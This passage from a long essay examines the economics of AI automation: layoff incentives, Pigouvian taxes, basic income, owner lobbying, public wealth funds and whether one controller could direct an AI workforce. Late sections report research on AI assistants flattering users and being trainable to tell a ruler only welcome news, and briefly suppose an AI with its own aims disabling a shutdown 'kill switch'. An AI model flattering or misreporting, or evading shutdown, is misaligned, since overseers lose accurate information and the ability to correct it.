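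Voluntary agreements to limit automation address the right problem, but every member profits by cheating. Firms can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI does, and by the time they find out, the rival has dismissed its staff and installed the systems. If only five of the ten firms kept an agreement, it would have a limited effect, since those five would still automate 52.5% of their jobs and the other five would automate 66.5%. Workers can bargain with their own employer for severance pay, but most of the lost sales fall on other companies that have no part in the negotiation.

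The tax that Falk and Tsoukalas favour charges each firm for the harm it does to the others:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = $31,500 per automated job

The tax cuts Brackwater's saving from $70,000 to $38,500. After subtracting the $3,500 it loses in sales, it has $35,000 left to cover conversion, so it stops at 35%. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the costs they impose on others.

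The tax makes firms as a group better off only if the government returns the revenue to them. Otherwise Brackwater's profit falls to $45,100 per original job, lower than in the untaxed race. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on displaced workers, through wage insurance or retraining. This would be fairer, but it gives employers a reason to oppose the tax, even though it corrects their collective mistake.

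The United States currently taxes labour more heavily than software and equipment, which is close to the reverse of an automation tax. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective rates at 25.5% and 5%. It draws on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who argued in 2020 that this gap had led companies to automate jobs that machines did hardly any better than people. Narrowing the gap would be easier than creating a new tax, since governments already tax both labour and equipment.

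A new tax would also need a way to count automated jobs. Tax authorities can inspect payrolls and AI purchases, but they would see no replaced workers at a company that has never employed anyone. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that firms might move the work to countries without the tax. The tax also would not preserve workers' leverage for long. Its rate depends on lost demand, not on the price of AI, so the same $31,500 would let firms automate 65% of jobs once AI was free.

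### Would a basic income help people find better work?

*Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs*, a reply to the paper in the newsletter Forward Future, argues that Falk and Tsoukalas reached their result on UBI by assumption. People with a guaranteed income can afford to retrain, wait for a good job or start a business. All of these would raise η, the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover, and in the paper's model, a higher η reduces the problem.

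This is a fair criticism, and Falk and Tsoukalas say they are not judging every possible UBI. But a higher η narrows the gap by making layoffs less harmful, without making them rarer. Suppose displaced workers recovered 65% of their pay instead of 30%. The lost demand would halve to $17,500 per job, and the best joint choice would rise from automating 35% of jobs to 52.5%. Firms choosing alone would automate 68.25% of jobs, slightly more than before. The same applies to insurance against losing a job to AI, such as the scheme Litan sets out in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

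Retraining also works only while there are jobs to retrain for. Under full automation, a basic income might be all people had to live on, and it would support their spending without giving any employer a reason to hire them.

Forward Future also points out that customers in the model see no difference between what people make and what AI makes. If people with secure incomes chose to pay extra for human work, a firm might lose customers by automating, which would give it a private reason to stop.

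### How much depends on the assumptions?

In the baseline model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector, so they can't make up for what workers stop spending. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore extend the model to let owners spend part of their profits on the sector's products. If they spent half, the ten firms would automate 63.6% of jobs, still far above 35%.

That result weakens the objection less than it appears to. With those numbers, owners spend $35,000 of each $70,000 saving, as much as displaced workers stop spending. Sales still fall because the cost of conversion lowers profits and nobody in the model receives that money as income. In reality, the engineers and consultants who install AI would earn it and spend much of it. Nobody in the model receives the firms' payments for AI either, though AI companies spend much of that money too.

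Such spending is large in 2026. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, says AI is supporting the US economy in two ways: rising share prices encourage shareholders to consume more, and companies are investing heavily in buildings and equipment. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from a16z, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in AI, predicts that spending by newly rich people would create whole new service industries. Those industries would help workers only as long as people can provide the services more cheaply or better than machines.

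Falling prices might also limit the drop in demand. The economist Albrecht makes this argument in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, responding to a similar scenario from the research firm Citrini in which layoffs and falling demand worsen each other without limit. When machines produce more, prices fall and people buy more, which Albrecht calls a natural brake. He adds that total output can't rise while every kind of spending falls.

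Both points are sound, but the firms in Falk and Tsoukalas's model settle at a stable level of automation rather than spiraling endlessly. Falk and Tsoukalas also concede that measuring income in dollars understates what people gain from cheaper goods, which is a serious omission. In the example, a government that valued a dollar of workers' income half as highly as a dollar of profit would forbid all automation, which makes sense only if nobody benefits from lower prices. But someone who has lost nearly all their income would gain little from a cheaper washing machine.

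Better AI can make the race worse even if it costs the same. Suppose AI produces 20% more than a person in each job. A firm that automates can then take customers from its rivals. Under the table's assumptions, the ten firms would automate 85% of jobs, although their best joint choice would still be 35%. Once all ten have automated, their market shares are back where they began. The tax would have to rise to remove this extra incentive to automate.

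The model also holds wages fixed. If layoffs pushed the wage down to $60,000, replacing a worker would save only $30,000, and the ten firms would automate about 28% of jobs. The share that would be best for the firms as a group would also fall, to 9%. Falk and Tsoukalas show that a flexible wage can shrink the gap between these two shares but not close it, unless pay falls so close to the cost of AI that firms have no reason to prefer one over the other. In that case, workers would keep their jobs but still lose most of their purchasing power.

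The model assumes a single sector, which probably understates the problem in one way, because people who lose jobs in one industry buy less from all the others. But it also leaves out new industries that might hire them. The model covers only one period, so workers have no time to find better jobs. If displaced workers eventually earned more than before, η would exceed one and firms would automate too slowly. Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely in the short run, because studies of past layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings.

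In the model, governments and central banks do nothing about falling demand. If they kept total spending constant, a layoff would no longer reduce other firms' sales. Both formulas would then give s/k, or 70%, and the conflict between firms would disappear. Workers would still lose their wages. Good economic management could therefore protect the owners from the trap without slowing automation.

For now, central banks may have the opposite problem. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, model an economy in which firms must invest heavily before a new technology makes them more productive, so demand and inflation rise first. Their evidence from large US banks is consistent with this. Since early 2023, credit for investment has grown about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank,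 even though the suppliers' interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic's research institute, show how mass displacement could coincide with a boom. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, yet output grows by 15% a year. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%, but workers as a group would earn as much as before once output had grown by a third. The scenario is not a forecast, and it derives growth from what AI can do, so it doesn't settle whether spending would keep up with output.

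### What has happened to jobs by 2026?

Brunner (2026), in *The Economics of AI Anxiety*, notes that the payments company Block cut 40% of its workforce and Snap 16%, and that Amazon cut 30,000 jobs within months. He argues that many such firms hired too many people during the pandemic, and quotes an executive's remark that AI gave them "air cover". Company announcements are poor evidence of whether AI caused the cuts, because investors may prefer to hear about AI rather than a hiring mistake.

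Payroll records are more reliable. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below its earlier trend than employment at firms without AI. The entire gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and it came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Wages did not respond.

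These results partly fit the model. Wages have so far stayed the same, as its baseline assumes, and a small firm has little reason to worry about how its hiring affects total demand. But even Denmark's largest companies sell to far more people than they employ, so the model doesn't explain why they kept their staff. They may find it harder to reorganise. The small firms employ too few people to change total employment, and Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in AI-exposed industries to firms adopting AI.

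In the United States, the effects seem to fall mainly on people starting their careers. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that employment fell among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while it held steady or rose among older workers in the same jobs. The decline began in 2022, when AI could do very little of this work, so something else probably caused part of it.

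Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the data on young workers, sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of unusually painful disruption.

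Falk and Tsoukalas say that mass layoffs together with falling profits in the industries that automate would support their theory. Ordinary models of competition predict that cheaper technology raises profits, so that combination would be hard to explain otherwise. They suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where many competing firms are adopting the same tools. They accept that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale. US corporate profits rose in the third quarter of 2026.

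## Would owners pay people to remain customers, and would that give people power?

Competing firms may keep automating the jobs that pay their customers, but their owners could still support a tax that funds payments to keep people buying. These payments wouldn't slow automation, since *The AI Layoff Trap* found that neither UBI nor a profit tax changes what a firm gains by replacing a worker. But they could sustain consumer spending. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites the futurist Martin Ford, who argues that if jobs stop providing consumers with purchasing power, something else will have to.

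In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (2026), cousin_it, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of argument a fallacy. Lions will eat the food people give them, but nobody gets rich by feeding lions. Suppose the founder of Brackwater pays $1,000 in tax, the government passes it on to households, and they spend it on Brackwater washing machines that cost $400 to make. The founder gets the $1,000 back but is still $400 poorer because of the cost of making the machines.

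But if other owners pay the tax, the founder gains $600, so an owner can have a selfish reason to want a UBI as long as others pay for most of it.

### Which owners gain from a basic income?

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models this conflict between owners. Everyone in the model buys one unit of each good in the same order, from the most basic to the most luxurious, until their money runs out. A poor household might buy only bread and shoes, while a richer one might also buy a dishwasher. Each good has one owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch, with exclusive rights to the method for mass-producing it.

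Mass production used to require skilled staff, and their higher pay created a market for more luxurious goods. Once AI does the skilled work, those wages disappear and everyone lives on what they earn from unskilled, or "raw", labour. Makers of luxuries then lose their customers, while makers of necessities gain because they still sell to everybody and no longer pay skilled staff.

A UBI funded by a tax on profits could bring some of those customers back. The number of goods that workers can afford is then

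l / (cO(1 − τ) + cNτ)

Here l is a worker's income from raw labour and τ is the tax rate on profits. Making one unit of a good takes cO units of raw labour by the old method and a smaller amount, cN, by mass production. Each unit of labour costs 1, so cO and cN are also costs in money. Anyone can use the old method, so an owner who charged more than cO would lose customers to small workshops. Each owner charges exactly cO and makes a profit of cO − cN on every sale.

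The denominator of the formula is what a good costs workers after they get part of the price back as UBI. Suppose l is 10, cO is 1 and cN is 0.5. Without a tax, workers can buy 10 goods. With a 50% tax, they get back half of the 0.5 profit on each good, so a good priced at 1 effectively costs them 0.75, and they can buy 13.3. The table gives all amounts per worker.

| Profit tax | UBI | Goods workers can buy | After-tax profit on each good | Total after-tax profit |
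|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 11.4 | 0.375 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 13.3 | 0.25 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 6 | 16 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

At a tax rate of 50%, owners pay 3.3 in tax. Workers spend all of it on more goods, but half covers the cost of making them, so owners get back only about 1.7 in profit. Their total after-tax profit falls from 5 to 3.3. The makers of the first ten goods bear the whole loss, because they would have sold to everyone anyway. The makers of the next 3.3 goods had no mass market before and now make a profit, so they want the UBI.

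How much the owners lose depends on what the goods cost to make. If cN were 0.1 instead of 0.5, a 50% tax would reduce total profits by only 9%, since nearly everything workers spent would return to the owners as profit. Owners could easily be generous if production were very cheap, but as a group they would still never gain from their generosity.

### One owner deciding, or many owners lobbying

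A single owner setting the tax would choose the lowest rate at which people could afford that owner's product. The maker of the eighth good would choose no tax, the maker of the twelfth 33%, and the maker of the sixteenth 75%.

A government may be unable to collect that much. If it can tax profits at no more than 50%, people can't afford the sixteenth good, and its maker would rather keep AI out of the economy so that skilled workers keep their wages. Saint-Paul calls this policy "post-Fordism". When the government can tax enough, he finds that the deciding owner does better by allowing AI and paying a UBI, because everyone then becomes a customer, while a ban keeps only skilled workers as customers. He proves this for an economy with two levels of skill. With a continuous range of skills, he proves it only for some owners, but a computer search found no exceptions.

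The outcome changes if owners compete by offering money to a policymaker. Suppose the choice is between no tax and a 50% tax. Each maker of the first ten goods would keep 0.25 more without the tax, so together they could pay up to 2.5 to stop it. The makers of the next 3.3 goods would each earn 0.25 with the tax and nothing without it, so together they could offer only about 0.8. Saint-Paul proves that this kind of lobbying reduces redistribution to zero. Only necessities are then mass-produced, and the middle class disappears.

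Makers of necessities might also lobby against AI. If they expect public pressure to force a high tax once AI has replaced skilled workers, they may prefer to keep paying those workers. A believable threat of redistribution could therefore delay automation.

Both arrangements are simplified, and real governments answer to voters as well as donors. Saint-Paul points out that workers want the same thing as the makers of luxuries, so giving workers more influence has the same effect as putting a maker of more luxurious goods in charge. But if people get a UBI this way, they already had political power before they received the money.

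### What the model leaves out

Production in the model still requires unskilled workers. In the example without a tax, mass production uses only half of their labour, and they spend the other half making things for the owners by the old method. Under full automation, l would be zero, and the formula would give zero goods at any tax rate, because the only taxed profits in the model come from selling to workers. This result reflects a limit of the model and isn't a forecast, since owners could still profit by selling to one another, and a government could tax those sales.

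Saint-Paul also assumes that the owners are too few for their own purchases to support mass production of anything. That exaggerates how much the makers of luxuries need the public, since a shipyard that loses its orders for cruise ships might build warships or yachts instead. The model also leaves out AI companies, because each owner controls the AI in their own factories. A real AI company could sell to makers of both bread and dishwashers, and might not care which of them survived.

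Prices in the model never fall, because each owner keeps all the gain from cheaper production. If competition pushed the price down to cN, workers in the example could buy 20 goods without any UBI, as many as under a 100% tax. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) finds that a UBI is easier to fund when a few firms make large profits than when firms compete strongly on price. But competition also makes a UBI less necessary for anyone who still has an income.

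### Why do AI executives want to share the gains?

Several heads of AI companies support payments or public ownership, but they rarely give a need for customers as the reason. Knight (2026) writes in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that these leaders want basic income to provide demand and political stability. Yet the remarks Knight cites from Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman don't mention demand for their products. Amodei's stated concern is fairness. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects that if AI permanently reduces the need for workers, governments will have to support a large part of the workforce, perhaps through a universal basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

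Altman now prefers collective ownership of computing power or shares to cash payments. According to Weeks, who writes a newsletter, he said, "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did." The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes an OpenAI plan that includes payments to citizens from AI-driven growth. Semafor reports that OpenAI has also described a version in which companies would donate shares to a fund that pays returns directly to citizens.

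Donald Trump gave a political reason for such a stake when he told reporters that if Americans benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. These are good reasons for a company to share its gains in 2026, when voters can elect people who will regulate it. But a company that shares its gains to win public approval will no longer need to do so if the public loses the power to hurt it.

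Lermen (2025), in *Universal Basic Income in an AGI Future*, doubts that promises from the powerful would hold. Musk has promised a "universal high income", but Lermen points out that one of his first moves in his government role was to defund foreign aid, including HIV treatment programmes. The government later reversed some of the cuts. This is weak evidence of how Musk would treat Americans, but it shows how easily a government can end payments to people who cannot vote in the country that pays them.

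### When do customers have leverage?

If the owners fund a universal basic income, people can threaten to stop spending it. That threat gives them leverage only if they can go without what the owners sell, act together, hurt the owners more than giving in would, and survive the owners' response.

Kulveit and colleagues include boycotts among the ways people now steer the economy, and they expect such methods to weaken as human consumers' share of resources shrinks. If households bought 2% of what an owner's companies sold, a complete boycott would reduce those companies' sales by only 2%.

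A boycott also gives little power to customers who live on the owner's money, because the owner can stop paying them. Suppose Brackwater's founder is the only taxpayer and the only seller. In a normal year, the founder pays each household $1,000, gets it back in sales and loses the $400 that the goods cost to make. If households boycott Brackwater and the payments continue, the founder loses the full $1,000 per household. If the founder then stops the payments, the founder loses nothing, which is $400 per household better than in a normal year, and the households have only their savings to live on.

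The boycott can work if a court or parliament can make the founder keep paying people. But then their power comes mainly from the court or parliament, and they could probably have used that power without a boycott.

Some owners would have more to fear from a boycott. In Saint-Paul's example with a 50% tax, the maker of the twelfth good depends on customers whose UBI comes mostly from taxes on other owners, and a boycott would wipe out that maker's profits. Such owners could help people defend the UBI, but the makers of necessities can outbid them.

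A wage is harder to withdraw than a UBI. Saint-Paul notes that a company may get away with not paying its profit tax, but if it needs skilled workers, it has to pay them or produce nothing.

### Boycotts, company towns and oil money

The Montgomery bus boycott, the most famous boycott in American history, only just met all four conditions. In December 1955 the Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up about three-quarters of bus passengers, stopped riding the city's segregated buses, and the bus company lost most of its business. They organised car pools and walked to work for more than a year, while the city prosecuted their leaders. In April 1956 the company announced that it would stop enforcing segregation, but the city went to court to make it continue. The buses were integrated only after the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the city's segregation law.

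So the boycott defeated the company but not the government behind it. The boycotters also did work that other people needed, which people living on a UBI would not. When the mayor asked white women to stop driving their Black maids to and from work, many refused.

Boycotts are easiest when customers can buy the same thing from somebody else. In 2023, conservative drinkers in the United States boycotted Bud Light after it worked with a transgender influencer, and it lost its place as the country's best-selling beer. The drinkers sacrificed very little because they could switch to rival brands, so brewery owners as a group lost much less than Bud Light's owners. If one group had owned every brewery, drinkers would have had to give up beer to boycott it.

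The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies gave in more often when a boycott got a lot of press coverage and when their sales or reputation were already declining. Bad publicity can therefore matter even when few people stop buying. It might still matter to an owner who wants admiration, but much less to one who also controls what people read.

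Company towns are a closer comparison to an economy in which owners fund their customers. In the early twentieth century, many American coal companies owned the houses their miners lived in and the shops where they bought food. Some paid advances on wages in scrip, tokens that only the company's shop had to accept at full value. A miner who refused to spend $10 of scrip did not hurt the company, which kept both the food and the money.

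Miners were sometimes better off than this suggests. The economic historian Price Fishback found in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?* (1986) that prices in company shops were often close to those in independent shops nearby. Miners' ability to work elsewhere protected them as customers. Mines competed for workers, so a company that charged too much for flour had to pay higher wages or lose its miners to another mine.

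When miners tried to use that labour to bargain, companies could use the other things they owned against them. In May 1920, the Stone Mountain Coal Company sent armed detectives to Matewan, West Virginia, to evict miners who had joined a union. Families who depended on one company for wages, housing and food had little to fall back on in a dispute. A government that supplied a UBI, housing and healthcare to people without jobs could pressure them similarly. So could a company whose "universal basic compute", an idea Altman has favoured, worked only on its own machines. Weeks warns that such private schemes could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on a corporation.

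A democracy can cut the payments it makes to its residents, as Alaska did. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil revenue. In 2016, facing a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, reducing it from roughly $2,050 a person to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that lawmakers could decide how much to pay each year, regardless of the formula in state law. Alaskans had no way to fight the cut as customers, but they could vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised a full dividend. Lawmakers have usually paid less than that since.

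People without a real vote can sometimes get money from a government that fears revolt. In 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, the king of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, housing and benefits. In 2020, when oil prices collapsed, the government stopped a cost-of-living allowance for state employees and tripled the sales tax to 15%. The 2011 spending was probably a response to the danger of revolt, which machines that do police work could greatly reduce.

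### A comfortable public without influence

Owners could pay a generous universal basic income without needing anything from the public. If world output grew a hundredfold, about 1% of it would be enough to pay everyone $15,000 a year. Owners might pay that out of kindness, to avoid trouble, or because they hardly noticed the cost.

Rose Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a scenario in which oligarchs govern behind an elected government. In it, small groups within the parties use biased AI systems to help choose the candidates, so every candidate approves of what the technology companies are doing. Hadshar worries that voters who live on handouts would campaign for larger payments and overlook the checks on power that they might need later.

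Hadshar expects governments to share some of the wealth, at least within rich countries. But she thinks people who live on handouts are less secure than people who can strike. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes and economic damage. If nobody worked and machines did the fighting, she suggests, people might be furious about a cancelled election, but the government might lose nothing.

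Trammell and Ho (2026) describe this worry in *Controlling the capital after AGI* but think it may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already supports large numbers of people whose labour it doesn't value highly, particularly the elderly. Trammell and Ho argue that such support can last because the people who fund it make one another pay. If one rich citizen cheats on taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make the cheat pay, and each of them knows the same would happen to anyone else who cheated.

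This reply is serious because it explains how support could continue even if the recipients have nothing to offer. It works best when there are many taxpayers and none of them can defy the rest. A group that controls most of the economy, or controls the AI that collects the taxes, might not fear punishment. Pensioners are also an imperfect comparison, because they vote in large numbers and many have working children who would otherwise have to support them.

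### Votes, shares and public funds

People would be in a stronger position if they had a right to the income that the owners couldn't cancel. Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. Charity gives them none. With a universal basic income, citizens can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those companies. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, also lets the government vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital would give citizens their own shares, so dividends wouldn't have to pass through the government.

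*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares a UBI with universal basic capital in an economy where AI can do all essential work. In principle, a high enough tax on capital can spread income as evenly as shared ownership. But under the tax, a few people still own the machines, and they have a reason to hide their wealth, move it abroad or lobby for the UBI to grow more slowly than their profits.

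Even if nobody abolished the payment, it could fall far behind average income by growing too slowly. Suppose a UBI starts at 20% of average income and rises by 3% a year while average income rises by 15%. It would be worth less than 7% of average income after ten years and about 2% after twenty. Dividends from a fixed share of the economy's capital would keep pace without a new vote each year. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell these shares or accumulate more of them, or ownership would become concentrated again.

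What people own also matters. In their analysis, income from AI software may rise sharply at first but eventually shrinks towards zero as a share of the economy, because software is easy to copy while computers and robots remain scarce. Revenue from a tax on the use of AI models would shrink with it. A public fund would therefore need to own data centres and robots, either directly or through the companies that have them. A country whose AI and machines belong to foreigners would have less to tax or share out.

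Shares give people less power than they appear to if whoever controls the company can ignore shareholders. Founders often hold shares with extra votes, and a person with one ten-millionth of a company can't change its policy alone. Dividends and votes also depend on courts that can make the company obey. People with secure ownership therefore still need a state that is independent of whoever controls the company. But income from shares has more legal protection than a universal basic income. A legislature can cut a basic income in an ordinary budget, whereas anyone taking away income from shares would have to break property law, which also protects rich owners.

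A public fund could use its votes more effectively than millions of small shareholders, but whoever ran it would gain a lot of power. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the US government take a half stake in the leading AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that his bill is meant to pay dividends and fund housing and other public needs. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that this would give the government major control over AI companies and a reason never to let them fail.

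A government that relies on dividends from AI companies may hesitate to regulate them. A president who could cast half the votes at every leading company would also be better placed to seize power. Appointing independent trustees or giving citizens the voting rights directly would reduce that danger, but either would make it harder for the fund to act quickly.

Trammell and Ho also consider giving citizens a "kill switch" for machines they own, which could shut the machines down or even destroy them. People could then stop part of the economy, much as striking workers do. They present this mainly to illustrate what real control over capital would mean, and they acknowledge the immense risks of building ways to destroy critical infrastructure. The idea also assumes that the switch would work. Someone who controls superhuman AI might use it to find a way to disable the switch, and an AI with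 its own aims might disable it without instructions.

No such arrangement exists yet for AI. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump planned to discuss giving Americans shares in AI companies, but that no legal mechanism existed for doing so. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanding existing investment accounts once unemployment reaches about 5%. These accounts can't currently hold stakes in AI companies. The policy reserves basic income and sovereign wealth funds for a time of unprecedented unemployment. Far fewer people would have jobs then, so far fewer would be able to strike.

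Hadshar hopes that if the remaining human work becomes more valuable before robots can do it, people will use their extra bargaining power to strengthen their institutions. They would have to ask for shares or constitutional protection when higher wages were easy to get.

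## Can one person direct a superhuman workforce?

A controller who no longer needed workers or customers would still have limited time and attention. Rulers have always dealt with this limit by delegating to people who wanted something in return. Whether AI could remove the need for human delegates depends on why it is hard for one person to run a large organisation.

### Too many decisions for one person

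In *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria tracked how 27 chief executives of large companies spent their days. The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours and attended an average of 37 meetings each week.

Suppose the founder of Brackwater works twelve hours a day without a break and has a million AI workers who each finish ten pieces of work a day. At one minute per piece, the founder could read 720 of each day's ten million pieces, or about one in 14,000, and would need 38 years to read them all.

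No head of a large organisation reads everything, though. The chief executive of a company as large as Amazon deals mainly with problems that others can't settle. Barack Obama said that no perfectly solvable problem reached his desk as president, because somebody else would have solved it.

The founder could organise the AI workers in the same way. If AI supervisors at each level settle nine of every ten matters and pass the tenth up, five levels reduce ten million matters a day to 100. The founder could then give each one about seven minutes. The rest of the job would be to set goals, forbid certain methods and decide which kinds of question must come to the top.

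This gives the founder control only if the right 100 matters arrive. If the supervisors at each level settle 1% of the matters the founder would have wanted to see, about 5% never arrive. If they settle 10%, the founder misses 41% and has no direct way of noticing.

Goals also leave many decisions open. AI workers whose goal is to make Brackwater the market leader have to decide whether that means revenue, profit or washing machines sold, and whether they may drive a rival into bankruptcy. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks and found that it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but even a model that interpreted every instruction correctly couldn't discover a preference that the founder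 had never formed.

Attention therefore limits how many choices are really the controller's own much more than it limits how many machines can act on the controller's orders.

### Knowledge that no ruler has

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners would fail however clever they were, because no one person has all the facts that planning requires. A shipper knows which freighter is sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. Much of this knowledge never appears in statistics and is soon out of date. Hayek concluded that "the man on the spot" should make decisions, and that prices could coordinate them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it without having to know about the mine.

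Soviet planners faced this problem. The economist Alec Nove estimated that the Soviet economy had about 12 million different products, counting each type of ball bearing and size of shoe separately. Planners could set targets only for broad groups of products, and factories met those targets in whatever way was easiest. A target in tonnes, for example, encouraged factories to make their products heavy.

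In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case because it can record knowledge that used to stay in people's heads and process far more information at the centre.

The model builds on a theory of ownership in which an asset's owner decides how to use it when a contract doesn't cover the matter. For example, a café manager who knows what the regulars order on rainy days takes that knowledge to the next job. The café's owners have good reason to let the manager make decisions and share in the rewards, because otherwise the manager might not bother to learn what customers want. If AI can learn this from sales records, the owners can own the knowledge too.

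Suppose a café wastes $20 of food a day when the manager does the ordering and $50 when head office does it, but head office saves $15 a day by buying in bulk. Local ordering is better because it costs $20 a day, while central ordering costs $35. If AI cuts head office's waste to $22, central ordering costs $7, and the chain has no reason to leave the decision to the manager. Pooling the records of many cafés increases head office's advantage, because a pattern from one café can improve forecasts for the others.

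The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find the early evidence largely consistent with this, and they warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that AI can also give individuals knowledge held by large organizations. A café chain's head office knows a lot about marketing and supply chains, and AI could give an independent café owner the same expertise. One person with AI might do work that used to take whole departments. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and cites a survey in which 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

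Goldfarb acknowledges that this depends on widespread access to the technology. His reply is therefore a good one if everyone can buy roughly the same AI, but it gives little reassurance about a controller who keeps a much better system private.

He also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies. That doubt is reasonable because a café chain can look up the market price of milk, but a planner who had abolished every market would have no market prices to consult. AI would also make the economy harder to plan, because firms and households that used it could change their own plans faster.

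But Hayek's argument concerns central planning, and one person could own an economy without planning it. In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange proposed a form of socialism in which publicly owned firms would respond to prices that planners adjusted until supply met demand. Many large companies already have their divisions buy from one another. Brackwater's founder could give each team of AI workers a budget and let the teams bid against one another for steel.

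Full automation would also change who holds local knowledge. Hayek's shipper could keep a tip about a half-empty freighter secret and profit from it. If machines ran the ships, they would report that information to their owner. The owner would still find it hard to know what people want, because people often discover whether they prefer a bigger kitchen or a shorter commute only when they have to choose. But a controller needs that knowledge only if they want to please the public.

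### Will anyone tell the ruler the truth?

Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less they dare to criticise him, so he can't tell real supporters from people who are pretending. He may overpay for loyalty because he doesn't know how much of it he has.

Fear distorts reports about ordinary facts too. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain. The true figure was about 200 million. The state took too much grain from the villages, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that death rates were higher in rural areas that produced more food per person. They attribute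 much of this to a system that set each area's deliveries in advance and couldn't adjust when the harvest fell short.

Some dictators tolerate critics because they need the information. In *Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued that independent journalists help a ruler find out which officials are failing. They found less media freedom in countries with more oil, especially under autocracy, which fits the idea that rulers with oil money depend less on good administration.

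Training can teach an AI adviser to lie as a frightened official would, even though it has no career or family to protect. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that all five tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, partly because people rating the answers sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. A ruler who gave low marks to every unwelcome report could train an AI to behave like the officials of 1958.

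A more careful ruler could test an AI adviser in ways that wouldn't work on a minister. The ruler could ask about events whose outcome the ruler already knows, or put the same question to a fresh copy that doesn't remember what pleased the ruler last time. Asking several advisers helps if they make different mistakes. If five advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Five copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes, so the majority would be wrong nearly 10% of the time.

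Honest advisers also need accurate data. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that people who fear punishment censor what they write online, which makes AI trained on their writing worse at predicting dissent. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warn that autocrats may trust such systems anyway and lose touch with their countries even faster.

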